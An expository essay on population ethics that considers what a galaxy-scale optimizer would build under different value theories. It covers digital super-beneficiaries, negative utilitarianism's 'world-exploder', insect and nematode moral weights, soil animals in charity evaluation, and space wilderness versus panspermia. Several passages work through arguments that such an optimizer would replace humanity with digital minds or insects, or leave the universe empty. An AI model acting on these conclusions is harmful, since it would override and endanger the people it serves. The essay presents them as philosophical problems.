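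An optimizer with a fixed budget faces a choice between Nozick's extreme and Parfit's. Suppose it has R units of resources, and a life that uses r units has a welfare of w(r). It can support R/r lives, so the total is

V = R × w(r)/r

An optimizer maximizing total welfare would favor the kind of life that gives the most welfare per unit of resources. Suppose a life that uses r units has welfare w(r) = ln r. A life is then worth living above 1 unit, and the most efficient life uses about 2.7 units and has a welfare of 1. With 1,000 units, the optimizer could support about 368 such lives, for a total welfare of 368, or a single rich life with a welfare of 6.9. It would choose the modest lives, which in this example are well above barely worth living. If w(r) = r² instead, welfare grows faster than resource use, and all the resources should go to one gigantic mind.

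Shulman and Bostrom draw the same contrast for the size of minds. If a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build it, the greatest total welfare comes from vast numbers of tiny minds, perhaps no more complex than an insect's. If welfare grows faster, the greatest total comes from a few giant minds. They doubt that human-sized minds would happen to be best, though some threshold near the human level might make them so.

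### Digital minds with stronger claims

Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. They argue that digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. A digital mind running thousands of times faster than a brain could have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Its designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures. It would also need no food or housing. In one of their illustrations, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

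Digital minds could also copy themselves quickly, but *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that this route conflates having many minds with having one mind that feels far more pleasure. Each copy may gain no more from resources than a human does, so the copies resemble Parfit's case, while the single ecstatic mind is closer to Nozick's utility monster. Someone who refuses to add many small claims together could reject the copies' combined claim but might still have to accept the claim of the ecstatic mind.

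Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, humans should hand over all their resources to digital minds and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. They recommend a compromise instead, but warn that people who reject utilitarianism would face a similar problem. If minds that can copy themselves quickly had the same right to a basic income as humans, each share could fall below what a human needs to survive, and if they had equal votes, they would control the government. Limits on copying might therefore be fair. They suggest that human societies would probably restrict reproduction too if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes.

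Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, asks which theories of value could object to completely replacing humans with super-beneficiaries. Suppose the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times her welfare. The table sets her welfare at 1, the highest a human can reach.

| Theory | Score for one human | Score for the ten replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 1 | 1,000 |
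| Average welfare | 1 | 100 |
| Prioritarian: sum of the square roots of welfare | 1 | 100 |
| Sum, ignoring welfare above the human maximum | 1 | 10 |

Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for those who are worse off, which reduces the advantage of the replacements but doesn't remove it. Under all four theories, each replacement is an improvement, so the best world has no humans left. Hong's alternative gives the same priority to worse-off groups, so humanity, as the worse-off group, has a stronger claim. To use it, someone has to decide which beings form a group, and different divisions could give different answers.

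### When only suffering counts

Strict negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering, gives an empty universe the best possible score, zero. A painless paradise would also score zero, but if even one inhabitant had a headache, the empty universe would score higher.

R. N. Smart's 1958 paper *Negative Utilitarianism* raised an objection to the principle that we should minimize suffering. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering and would be the ruler's duty. Smart thought that such a "benevolent world-exploder" would be acting wickedly. He was responding to Karl Popper, who had proposed the reduction of suffering alongside principles against intolerance and tyranny. Smart replied that tyranny is wrong because it leads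 to misery in the long run, so the principle against it would not rule out an explosion that left no one to suffer.

Knutsson accepts that negative utilitarianism has this implication, but argues that total utilitarians can't fairly object to it, because their own view has a similar one. Total utilitarianism implies that it would be right to painlessly kill everyone in a paradise without suffering and replace them with beings who have slightly more welfare in total. Knutsson finds this more objectionable than Smart's case, because killing to prevent something terrible, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, seems easier to justify than killing to create more happiness. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson also grants that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts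 for classical utilitarianism.

Utilitarians of both kinds can reply that killing everyone is very unlikely to be the best option in practice. Knutsson lists reasons why a negative utilitarian might agree. Life capable of suffering could evolve again on Earth, and surviving humans might have reduced the suffering of wild animals or of beings elsewhere in the universe. But these reasons depend on the killer having limited control, so they would not stop an agent that could empty every reachable galaxy and keep it empty. A total utilitarian with the same power could replace everyone without much risk of failure. Knutsson's argument undermines a reason for preferring total to negative utilitarianism, but leaves both theories with conclusions that most people would reject. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to avoid a duty to end all sentient life by basing negative utilitarianism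 on needs instead of pleasure and pain.

Milder suffering-focused views multiply suffering by a weight k before subtracting it from happiness. MacAskill puts k at roughly 4 to 10 in draft work that allows for uncertainty about which moral view is right. On such a view, a future is good overall if suffering makes up less than 1/(1 + k) of all the happiness and suffering in it, which is about 9% for a weight of 10 and about 0.1% for a weight of 1,000. If suffering would make up 1% of the total in a settled galaxy, someone who uses a weight of 10 would welcome the settlement, while someone who uses 1,000 would want the galaxy left empty.

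Adding up happiness and suffering requires a common unit for pleasure and pain. Shulman's 2012 essay argued that hardware optimized for pain (dolorium) would produce as many units per joule as hardware optimized for pleasure (hedonium). Knutsson (2017) compares this to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody can answer without knowing what counts as a unit of each. One proposed unit is the smallest difference in pleasure that someone can notice, but a machine built to produce as many of these differences as possible might not strike us as feeling very much. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions an Epicurean view on which the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If that is right, hedonium could be no better than contentment.

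### Three kinds of wellbeing and three universes

Shulman and Bostrom's examples suggest how differently an optimizer would act on the three theories of wellbeing that agree about helping a poor family.

| Wellbeing consists of | What an optimizer might build | What the other two theories could object to |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Hedonium | It may want nothing and achieve nothing |
| Satisfied desires | Minds that want at least fourteen stars to exist | They may feel no pleasure and have no friends or knowledge |
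| A list of goods | Minds with vast knowledge, lasting friendships and ever more elaborate projects | The same energy could produce far more pleasure or satisfy far more desires |

The fourteen stars are Shulman and Bostrom's example of a desire that is trivially easy to satisfy. If a desire is whatever best explains how a goal-directed system behaves, a mind might not need to be conscious to have one. Some philosophers exclude unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Excluding them would not help much, since designers could give digital minds desires close to those of humans, such as for love and knowledge, and satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources.

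The theories partly agree. Pummer (2017) notes that most people who believe in several kinds of wellbeing accept that pleasure is one of them, so they would see some value in hedonium. If the values of the different goods are added together, enough pleasure could make up for the missing friendship and knowledge, but if they are multiplied, the missing goods could make hedonium almost worthless.

### The case for adding

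The best argument for adding up welfare is that one person's welfare doesn't count for less just because many other happy people exist. Bostrom calls a view "aggregative" if it accepts this. Suppose a girl recovers from a painful illness on one of 10²² inhabited worlds. Her relief is as great as it would be if hers were the only world, and she could fairly object to being told that her recovery hardly matters because so many strangers in other galaxies are already well. If each recovery matters equally, a trillion recoveries matter a trillion times as much as one, even if nobody can picture the difference.

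This argument is most convincing for people who will exist whatever anyone decides. Applying it to creating people requires a further step, because a girl who never exists has no illness to recover from and no complaint. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If that is right, nobody has a duty to fill galaxies with new minds.

Taken strictly, Narveson's slogan also has strange results. Hong adapts a case from Parfit to show this. If the present generation conserves the environment, it will have a welfare of 100, and so will the next generation. If it exploits the environment, it will have 110, and a different set of people will be born with 50. Those people would never have existed under conservation, so exploitation makes nobody worse off and, on the strict reading, it can't be the worse choice.

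Defenders of adding can also argue from miserable lives. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would be in agony from birth to death, and the obvious reason is what that life would be like for the child. If this can count against creating a life, it is hard to see why a wonderful life should never count in favour of creating one. Some philosophers defend this asymmetry, but they need to explain it. Someone who finds no explanation convincing can still oppose turning the galaxies into hedonium, for example because she doubts that it would contain anyone whose life was going well, or because she thinks it wrong to kill the people already here.

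## Counting insects and other small animals

Somebody who adds up the happiness and suffering of different people has no obvious reason to leave out other animals that can feel. Most animals are tiny, and there are so many of them that they might account for nearly all of the total. For each kind of animal, the calculation multiplies three numbers:

total weight = number of animals × probability that they are sentient × moral weight of each one if they are

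An animal is sentient if it has experiences that feel good or bad to it, and its moral weight is how much its welfare can count compared with a human's. There are about 8 × 10⁹ people, and philosophers often put the number of insects at about 10¹⁹. On those figures, insects together outweigh people unless an insect's probability of being sentient, multiplied by its moral weight if it is, is below 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. To conclude that people outweigh insects, someone who gives insects only a 1% chance of being sentient must also believe that a sentient insect counts for less than about one 12-millionth of a human.

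### Checking the counts

The figure of 10¹⁹ is for all arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) combined measurements from about 500 sites and estimated that the world's soils contain 10¹⁹ arthropods, to within a factor of two. More than 95% of these are mites and springtails, which are not insects. That leaves at most about 5 × 10¹⁷ insects in the soil, and arthropods living above ground add little to the count.

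Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, report that the author of an older, widely copied estimate of 10¹⁸ insects thought it was probably right only to within a factor of 100. They also found that the first published estimate of the number of ants appeared in a children's book, with no calculation. Other researchers, whose work they discuss, used leaf-litter samples to estimate that there are 2 × 10¹⁶ ants, or 2.5 million per person. Nematodes, which are mostly microscopic worms, outnumber all of these. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther, in *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*, estimate that the world's surface soils contain 4.4 × 10²⁰ of them.

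| Animals | Number | Number per person | Probability × weight at which they equal humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 million | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Soil insects | at most 5 × 10¹⁷ | at most 60 million | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Soil arthropods | 10¹⁹ | 1.2 billion | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Soil nematodes | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 55 billion | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Counting only true insects makes the break-even point 20 times higher. That is a small correction, because people's guesses about an insect's moral weight differ by far more than a factor of 20.

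### What one insect weighs

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has estimated moral weights for 11 farmed species. It starts from an animal's welfare range, the difference between the best and worst that the animal can feel at any one time. It assumes that welfare consists of pleasure and pain, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them.

Nobody can measure an insect's pleasure directly, so the researchers began with what pleasure and pain might do for an animal. Pleasure and pain might mark things as good or bad, let the animal compare options, or help it learn. The researchers searched the scientific literature for more than 100 traits connected with these functions, then used several models to turn the traits into welfare ranges, measured relative to a human range of 1. They combined the models by simulation, adjusted for the possibility that some animals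 fit more experience into each second, and multiplied the result by the probability that the species is sentient.

| Species | Median estimate | Span from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |

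These figures compare the intensity of feelings at a given moment. They don't mean that three chickens are worth one person, because a person lives much longer than a chicken. But at any given moment there are 60 million insects for each person. If every soil insect had the black soldier fly's figure of 0.013, insects would together count for about 800,000 times as much as humanity. With the silkworm's 0.002, they would count for about 125,000 times as much.

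Rethink Priorities calls its estimates placeholders, and the lower ends of the insect ranges round to zero. Bob Fischer, who led the project, has since published revised figures that are several times higher for shrimp and black soldier flies. The method scores each trait as present or absent, so an animal with even one trait in a hundred gets roughly a hundredth of the full score. It can hardly produce a weight of one hundred-millionth, which is about how low the weight would have to be for people to count for more in total. The method gives some evidence about whether bees matter more than flies, but very little about whether a fly's weight is a hundredth or a billionth.

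Humans still wouldn't come first if animals were weighted by their number of neurons, as a sceptic might prefer. Rethink Priorities distrusts neuron counts as the only measure. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) cites an informal estimate of 10²³ to 10²⁴ neurons on Earth, most of them in small land arthropods, fish and nematodes. All human brains together contain about 7 × 10²⁰, less than 1% of that total. A nematode has only about 300 neurons, but under this weighting the world's nematodes together would count for about 190 times as much as humanity.

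If moral weight rises with the square of the number of neurons, people have more total weight than ants or nematodes. The world's ants then have the weight of fewer than 200,000 people, and its nematodes the weight of about 5,000. The number of possible pairs of neurons also grows roughly as the square, which could justify this rule if connections matter more than cells. But real neurons connect to only a tiny fraction of the others, so the number of actual connections grows much more slowly.

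Weighting by body mass brings the totals for small animals and humans closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that all land arthropods together have a dry mass of about 300 million tonnes, similar to that of people and their livestock. Fayle and Klimes note that ants alone have about a fifth of the mass of humanity. However, body mass is a poor guide to how much a being can feel. Weighting by it would make one blue whale count for more than a thousand people, and would give a person more moral weight for gaining fat.

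Even if insects are probably not sentient, the probability that they are may be too high to ignore. A table headed *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* lists average probabilities of sentience of 47% for bees, 30% for ants and 7% for *C. elegans*, the nematode that biologists study most. Rethink Priorities finds no good argument for going below 1% for any of the invertebrates it examined. Ignoring probabilities below one in a thousand would therefore exclude none of these animals. A cut-off at 10% would exclude the nematodes, but few people would excuse a surgeon for skipping the anaesthetic because the patient had only a 7% chance of feeling the knife.

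### The rebugnant conclusion

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who works on animal ethics, considers a classical utilitarian who must choose between bringing a small population of humans or a very large population of ants into existence. Suppose each ant would feel much less pleasure than a human, but the ants together would feel more than the humans. The utilitarian should then choose the ants, other things being equal. Sebo calls this the rebugnant conclusion, after Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

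Sebo adds a harder case that he calls Pascal's bugging. Microbes have an extremely low chance of being sentient and could feel extremely little if they were, but there might be enough of them to outweigh everyone else. Sebo compares this to a gamble with a tiny chance of creating a vast number of happy people. The arithmetic is the same, although the uncertainty in the gamble is about whether the people will exist rather than whether they would be sentient.

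A person who dislikes these conclusions can reject one of the assumptions behind them. She might deny that welfare is only pleasure and pain. If it includes other things, the wellbeing of humans and ants could be impossible to compare. She might also deny that a greater total is always better, or that people must bring about the best outcome. Sebo thinks accepting the rebugnant conclusion is better than giving up some or all of these assumptions. He argues that self-interest and an inability to grasp large numbers intuitively would probably bias human intuitions on the subject, so people should expect some true conclusions to seem absurd.

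He then argues that the conclusion may have little effect on what people should do soon. Nobody knows how to give insects good lives, especially since many species produce huge numbers of young that die almost at once. Humanity might also have to survive and flourish for a long time before it could help small animals on a large scale. For example, global warming tends to favour smaller animals. If their lives are good, warming might raise total welfare for a while, but it would still be bad in the long run if it endangered the civilization that could later spread happy minds beyond Earth.

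Sebo doesn't expect these reasons to last, because they all depend on people having limited knowledge and power. He writes that the best population in the far future will probably be either "a much larger population of much smaller beings" or a much smaller population of much larger ones. He thinks happy artificial minds could probably be more numerous than biological ones and have better lives. He also points out that people see human-sized minds as normal, but we would look like utility monsters to a much smaller being.

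The problem remains even if one rejects utilitarianism. *Ethics for a tragic world* (O'Brien 2026) responds to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who considers the possibility that insects have strong rights against harm. If they do, ploughing a field is a serious wrong, however little each insect feels. Birch adapts Gandhi's principle that a person may harm a sentient being only to sustain himself or to protect those in his care. The ideal is a forest hermit who lives on fruit and nuts. O'Brien replies that the hermit can't clear land or build anything, and that quintillions of insects would go on suffering around him. O'Brien would prefer humanity to act as a steward for all sentient beings, which could eventually mean using technology to reduce suffering in nature. Concern for insects would dominate on the rights view because most of what people do would be forbidden, whereas O'Brien's stewardship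 would require an enormous amount of work.

### Where this would leave people

*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reviews three books on the moral standing of animals and machines, including one by Birch and one by Sebo. It begins with two claims that many people would find reasonable: that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain, and that many insects have at least a millionth of a human's capacity. With 10¹⁹ insects, it follows that insects outweigh humanity by more than a thousand to one. Counting only true insects lowers this to about 60 to one at most, which is still enough to make their welfare the more urgent concern.

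The reviewers, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, think that Birch and Sebo both stop short of the radical conclusions their arguments lead toward. Birch would let panels of citizens decide which precautions are proportionate. The reviewers imagine a panel with seats allotted by population, probability of sentience and degree of sentience. If insects have a 10% chance of having a millionth of human sentience, they would get about a hundred seats for every human seat, or about six using the smaller insect count. The reviewers ask what in Birch's principles rules out tearing down London to save the insects that die there each year, though an ordinary panel would never vote for it. They also ask why Sebo assumes that people should keep meeting their own needs.

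The reviewers, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, both accept that if such principles are correct, humanity belongs far down the order of priority. One is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve the priority they usually get, while the other would rather replace or qualify any principle that leads to that conclusion. They don't say which of them holds which view, and in the draft they circulated in September 2025, they took neither side.

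In *Ethics and Insecticide*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that if animal suffering matters morally, then so does insect suffering, and driving a car or building a house becomes monstrous. He finds this absurd, so he denies that animal suffering is morally important. A less drastic way to avoid that conclusion would be to hold that a dog's suffering matters a great deal and an insect's matters only a trillionth as much.

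She would then need a reason for the trillionth. One could be that species have unequal status, so that the same amount of pain counts for less in an insect than in a person. Rethink Priorities considers this view very hard to defend, but grants that someone who holds it could reasonably discount the estimates. If soil insects are given the black soldier fly's weight, an insect's pain would have to count for about 800,000 times less than equal pain in a person to bring their total level with humanity's.

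Unequal status can also work against people. If humans outrank insects because they are more rational or have richer emotions, a future machine or engineered animal with more of these qualities might outrank humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it "suspiciously self-serving" to suppose that the only threshold that matters lies just below us. A defender can answer that full status might require a capacity that a being either has or lacks, such as the ability to understand moral reasons, so a cleverer machine would only be our equal. But a trillion such machines could still outweigh humans by number.

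### Soil animals and the value of charity

Something like this takeover has already happened in the estimates that some donors use to compare charities. In the transcript of *Ethics and Insecticide*, Michael Huemer, a philosopher who defends ethical vegetarianism, suggests that we need to count only the bugs our actions affect. Matthew Adelstein answers with the researcher Brian Tomasik's rough estimate that each dollar given to GiveWell, which funds cheap ways of saving human lives, reduces the number of insects alive at any time by about 14,000. People who survive need food and space, and they take over land where insects lived.

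Vasco Grilo, who publishes cost-effectiveness estimates, extended the calculation to smaller animals in *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* (2025). He gives a random nematode an expected welfare range of 6.68 × 10⁻⁶, a three-hundredth of the silkworm's, but the total for the world's nematodes is still more than 350,000 times humanity's. He concludes that most charitable projects, whether they help people or farm animals, have their largest effects on soil animals, through changes in land use.

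Whether these animals' lives are good or bad makes a large difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose that $100 buys one extra year of healthy human life and, on Tomasik's figure, leaves 1.4 million fewer insects alive for a year. Suppose also that a year of insect life is as good, or as bad, as one ten-thousandth of a healthy human year. The effect on insects is then equivalent to gaining 140 healthy human years if their lives are bad, or losing 140 if their lives are good.

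| Insects' lives are | Effect on people | Effect through insects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +1 | +140 | +141 |
| Good | +1 | −140 | −139 |
| Equally likely to be either | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 51% likely to be bad | +1 | +2.8 | +3.8 |

If the effect on insects is exactly as likely to be good as bad, the two possibilities cancel out and only the human benefit counts, but a shift of just half a percentage point makes the insects matter more. Grilo's *Debate* (2025) argues similarly that organisations using Rethink Priorities' numbers shouldn't neglect soil animals merely because the effect on them might be either good or bad. He is right that uncertainty about the sign doesn't make an effect small, but it does make the advice very unstable, because a single new study of nematodes could turn the best charity on the list into the worst.

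If soil animals have bad lives, farming that uses more land is good because it leaves fewer of them. This favors beef, which uses a lot of land. A commenter on *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals* found the point about land interesting but would not conclude that people should eat more beef, at least without an analysis of the whole food system.

Another reply is that the numbers don't apply to such simple creatures. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* reports that Fischer thinks the method behind Rethink Priorities' estimates is unsuitable for silkworms and for anything equally simple or simpler. It also argues that microorganisms far outweigh nematodes on the same assumptions that make nematodes far outweigh people.

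Fischer's limit excludes nematodes and microorganisms, but it may not exclude ants and termites. *Prioritise soil animals over farmed invertebrates?* (Grilo, November 2025) argues that the individual welfare of ants and termites should be similar to that of the farmed invertebrates that some charities already try to help. By Grilo's count, soil ants and termites outnumber farmed shrimp about 650,000 to one. A charity that counts each shrimp's welfare therefore needs another reason to leave out ants, such as knowing how to kill a shrimp painlessly but not how to improve an ant's life.

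### When the optimizer chooses the number

For an optimizer with the resources of many galaxies, it no longer matters how many insects happen to live on Earth. It chooses how many beings of each kind to make, and its supply of energy sets the limit, so it compares the kinds by this score:

probability of sentience × moral weight / power that each being uses

Uncertainty about whether wild bees' lives are good or bad also largely stops mattering, because an optimizer that maximizes happiness can design bees whose lives are good. Short lives don't matter either, unless death is bad in itself, because a new bee can replace each one that dies. The remaining question is how much value bees produce from a given amount of resources.

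A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, uses about 20 watts and has 86 billion neurons. A honeybee's brain weighs about a milligram and has about a million neurons. If a gram of bee brain uses as much power as a gram of human brain, a bee's brain needs about 14 millionths of a watt, and 20 watts could run 1.4 million bee brains. If instead each neuron uses the same power in both species, 20 watts could run 86,000. The table shows the combined moral weight of the bees in each case, counting one human brain as 1 and leaving out the power needed for bodies.

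| How much one bee counts | 1.4 million bees | 86,000 bees |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities' median, 0.071 | 99,000 | 6,100 |
| In proportion to neurons | 16 | 1 |
| In proportion to brain mass | 1 | 0.06 |
| In proportion to the square of neurons | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |

Rethink Priorities' figure already includes the probability that bees are sentient. Applying a 47% chance of sentience to the other three rows would cut the bees' score roughly in half and turn the two exact ties into narrow wins for the human. The optimizer therefore fills the galaxies with bees or makes none at all, depending on the rule, and nobody has evidence good enough to choose between these rules. For the optimizer, the choice between weighting by Rethink Priorities' figures and weighting by neurons can change the winner, while on Earth it changes only the size of the small animals' lead.

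An optimizer that favors bees over humans may favor even smaller animals over bees. Suppose that moral weight rises with the square root of the number of neurons and that every neuron uses the same power. Then, for the same energy, bees yield about 290 times as much moral weight as humans, and nematodes about 17,000 times as much. Multiplying by the probability of sentience, 47% for bees and 7% for nematodes, reduces these figures to about 140 and 1,150, which still favors nematodes. The optimizer would keep moving to simpler minds until the probability of sentience fell faster than efficiency rose. If moral weight rises faster than energy use, it would instead move towards the giant minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe.

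It would also have no reason to keep natural bees. *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025), a blog post by Schwitzgebel, takes its example from a novel in which a scientist breeds gnats that feel intense joy for a few hours and then die. Schwitzgebel gives these "yayflies" a 0.1% chance of being sentient and, if they are, a millionth of a human lifetime's pleasure each. He assumes that 100 million of them could hatch every day for the cost of sustaining one person. Over a human lifetime of 100,000 days, their expected pleasure comes to 10,000 human lifetimes. (The post gives 1,000, which is a slip in the multiplication.)

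The assumption about resources favors the flies. It is based on weight, since 100 million flies weigh about as much as one large person, but the person lasts for decades and the flies must be replaced every day. A hundred kilograms of insects contains roughly 150,000 kilocalories, about 60 times what a person eats in a day. Correcting for this reduces the flies' advantage to a factor of at most 170, and less if the larvae waste much of their food. The calculation still favors the flies, even though it assumes odds of a thousand to one against their feeling anything.

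Giving humans a higher moral status than bees could stop the optimizer from choosing bees over humans, but only if the difference were extreme. If a bee's welfare counts for a thousandth as much as equal welfare in a human, the largest figure in the table falls from 99,000 to 99, and the optimizer still chooses bees. A status that no number of bees could outweigh would prevent this, but the optimizer would then look for whatever has that status and needs the least energy. That is unlikely to be a living human, who needs food and a planet to live on.

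## Preserving nature and spreading life

Many people who love a forest value the forest itself, which grew without anyone planning it, as well as the animals in it. They would be sorry to lose it even if they learned that most of its insects suffered. This love of nature combines a wish to leave nature alone with a wish for life to thrive, and on Earth the two rarely conflict. Fencing off an old wood, for example, stops people from interfering with it and also keeps many plants and animals alive. On a lifeless planet such as Mars, the two wishes would conflict, because leaving the planet alone would keep it barren, and bringing it to life would change almost everything on its surface.

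An optimizer that valued untouched nature would leave nearly all of the universe it could affect as it is, while one that valued living nature would put life on every planet that could support it. A person who has spent thirty years protecting wetlands may not know which of these she would prefer, because her work has never required her to choose between them.

### Respect for lifeless worlds

The philosopher Holmes Rolston (1986), in *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, thinks people ought to preserve "formed integrity" wherever they find it. This is his term for the distinct form and history that gravity, volcanoes and weather have given each planet and moon. He rejects the picture of Earth as a treasure surrounded by waste, and he argues that asking what Jupiter is good for keeps us from asking whether it is good. He also thinks we shouldn't condemn Mars for being unlike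 Earth, just as we don't condemn a rock for not being a tree.

Under Rolston's six rules, people should respect places that deserve a proper name for what they are, rare extremes, places with an eventful history, places where nature is still active or might become so, beautiful places, and places that would change how we see everything else. The rules allow mining and even destruction. He might let engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown on Mare Imbrium, a lunar plain, but not in the crater Tycho, which has more historical interest.

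He also finds "a kind of baseline value in every rock and cloud", because nature made those too, but thinks this value too slight and widespread to guide action. That seems right for a mining company choosing a site, but an optimizer could add up these slight values across 10²² star systems, and the total might exceed the value of every canyon in our own. Rolston asks for respect towards particular places and never proposes such a sum. Yet even his rule about proper names might cover a vast number of places. He counts 25 worlds more than a thousand kilometres across in our solar system. If other stars have as many, the affectable universe contains about 2.5 × 10²³ such worlds, each with its own landscape. His rule about rarity would protect a smaller share, since rings like Saturn's may be common among so many planets.

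Other writers have proposed similar protections. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) finds that they tend to cite the US Wilderness Act or the Antarctic Treaty as precedents, and that they propose protecting whole planets or moons.

### Why one eighth is nearly everything

*How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) proposes that humanity use no more than one eighth of the solar system's exploitable material while economic growth remains exponential. The limit covers planets, moons, asteroids and comets, but not the Sun.

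If use grows at a steady annual rate g, it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Starting from one eighth, use reaches a quarter after one doubling, a half after two, and everything after three. The growth rate affects only how long this takes.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Time from one eighth to everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 105 years |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 60 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 22 years |

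(Strictly, what matters is the total used so far, not the amount used each year, but after a long period of steady growth both double at the same pace.)

The use of iron has grown at roughly 3.5% a year since the early Industrial Revolution. Even with this limit, the asteroid belt would supply over a million times as much iron as Earth's known reserves, but that is only about 20 doublings. If use kept growing at 3.5%, people would reach the limit in about 400 years. They would then have 60 years to build an economy that needed no new material. The Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but using it would add only about 60 years. Elvis and Milligan chose three doublings as a compromise. A later warning would leave too little time to stop, while a much earlier one would depend too heavily on the exact growth rate and might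 look like a false alarm.

They argue from prudence for the sake of future people, not from the worth of asteroids. Their "thin" concept of wilderness rules out regular economic use but allows visits and some pollution. They also accept that people might set the limit aside if growth stopped being exponential, or if humanity had a reliable way to stop it. An optimizer that could halt its own growth at will would already meet the second condition, so the one-eighth principle would give it no reason to spare anything.

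Exponential growth could not continue far beyond the solar system anyway. At 3.5% a year, an economy would grow from one star system to 10²² in about 1,500 years, but light crosses only a small part of our galaxy in that time. If we ignore the expansion of space, ships travelling at a constant speed reach a volume that grows with the cube of time. A civilization growing this way would reach one eighth of its final volume halfway through its expansion, when it could still have billions of years left.

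### Keeping the cosmos as a reserve

Someone who values untouched worlds for their own sake would want a reserve no matter how slowly people expanded. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the possibility of keeping most of the accessible cosmos as a nature preserve. They point out that settlement might be a catastrophe on this view however people divided up the stars, since even equal shares would leave the galaxies settled.

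If every untouched star system counts equally, Earth's wild places hardly matter. An agent with this value would give up all of them to keep two lifeless systems from being settled. It would also have reason to welcome anything that kept people from leaving the solar system, including human extinction. Few conservationists would accept this, and most would say a living wilderness matters more than a dead one. But if they are right, there is a case for turning barren planets into living ones.

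A conservationist could answer that only life that arose without human help has this extra value. She would then have a strong reason to protect any alien life. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that widespread colonization would leave no pristine biospheres, because settlers would probably have to replace local ecosystems with imported ones. NASA changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid even a remote risk of contaminating Jupiter's moon Europa.

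### Filling the galaxy with life

In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space*, Mautner (2009) defends the opposite programme. All known organisms share a cycle in which genes code for proteins and proteins help copy the genes. Mautner uses "biotic ethics" for the view that this cycle is valuable and should be kept going. "Panbiotic ethics" is the view that there should be as much of it as possible, in every habitat that life can reach.

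Mautner argues that organisms behave as if survival and reproduction were their purpose, so this is in effect the purpose of life, and humans share it because they are alive. This argument is weak, since a description of what organisms do doesn't tell us what anyone should do. Mautner's estimates of how much life is possible don't depend on this argument. They start with 10²² kilograms of carbon-rich asteroids, which also contain water and other nutrients and could yield 6 × 10²⁰ kilograms of living matter. If each person needs 100 tonnes of living matter to support them, that is enough for 6 × 10¹⁵ people, about 750,000 times today's population. If one star in ten has similar resources, the galaxy could support ten billion times as many, or 6 × 10²⁵ people.

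These figures are for one moment, but Mautner also proposes measuring life in kilogram-years, the mass of living matter multiplied by how long it lasts. An agent could gradually turn all the galaxy's ordinary matter into living matter and energy to sustain it. By Mautner's estimate, this would support about ten billion people for 10³⁷ years. That comes to 3 × 10⁴⁸ kilogram-years, but the galaxy would have roughly as many people at any time as Earth has now. A thousand times as many people for a thousandth of the time would give the same total if each kilogram used the same power. Mautner thinks it preferable for life to last as long as possible, but the measure doesn't include that preference.

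The measure also favours whatever stays alive on the least energy. Microbes deep in Earth's crust live far more slowly than birds, so an agent maximizing kilogram-years might fill the galaxy with such microbes. Someone who supported the programme because she loved birdsong would get almost none of it. Mautner says quality of life matters too and people may wish to maximize conscious life, but an agent would need a different value function to pursue either.

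### Sending microbes to other stars

Directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of other worlds with life (usually microbes), might be possible long before people could travel to other stars. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) describes one method, in which lasers push lightweight probes to high speed and magnetic or electric sails slow them down on arrival. According to Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar flight, recent work suggests that a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried spores would be enough. Mautner would add hardy plant spores and the dormant forms of microscopic animals, to give evolution a head start.

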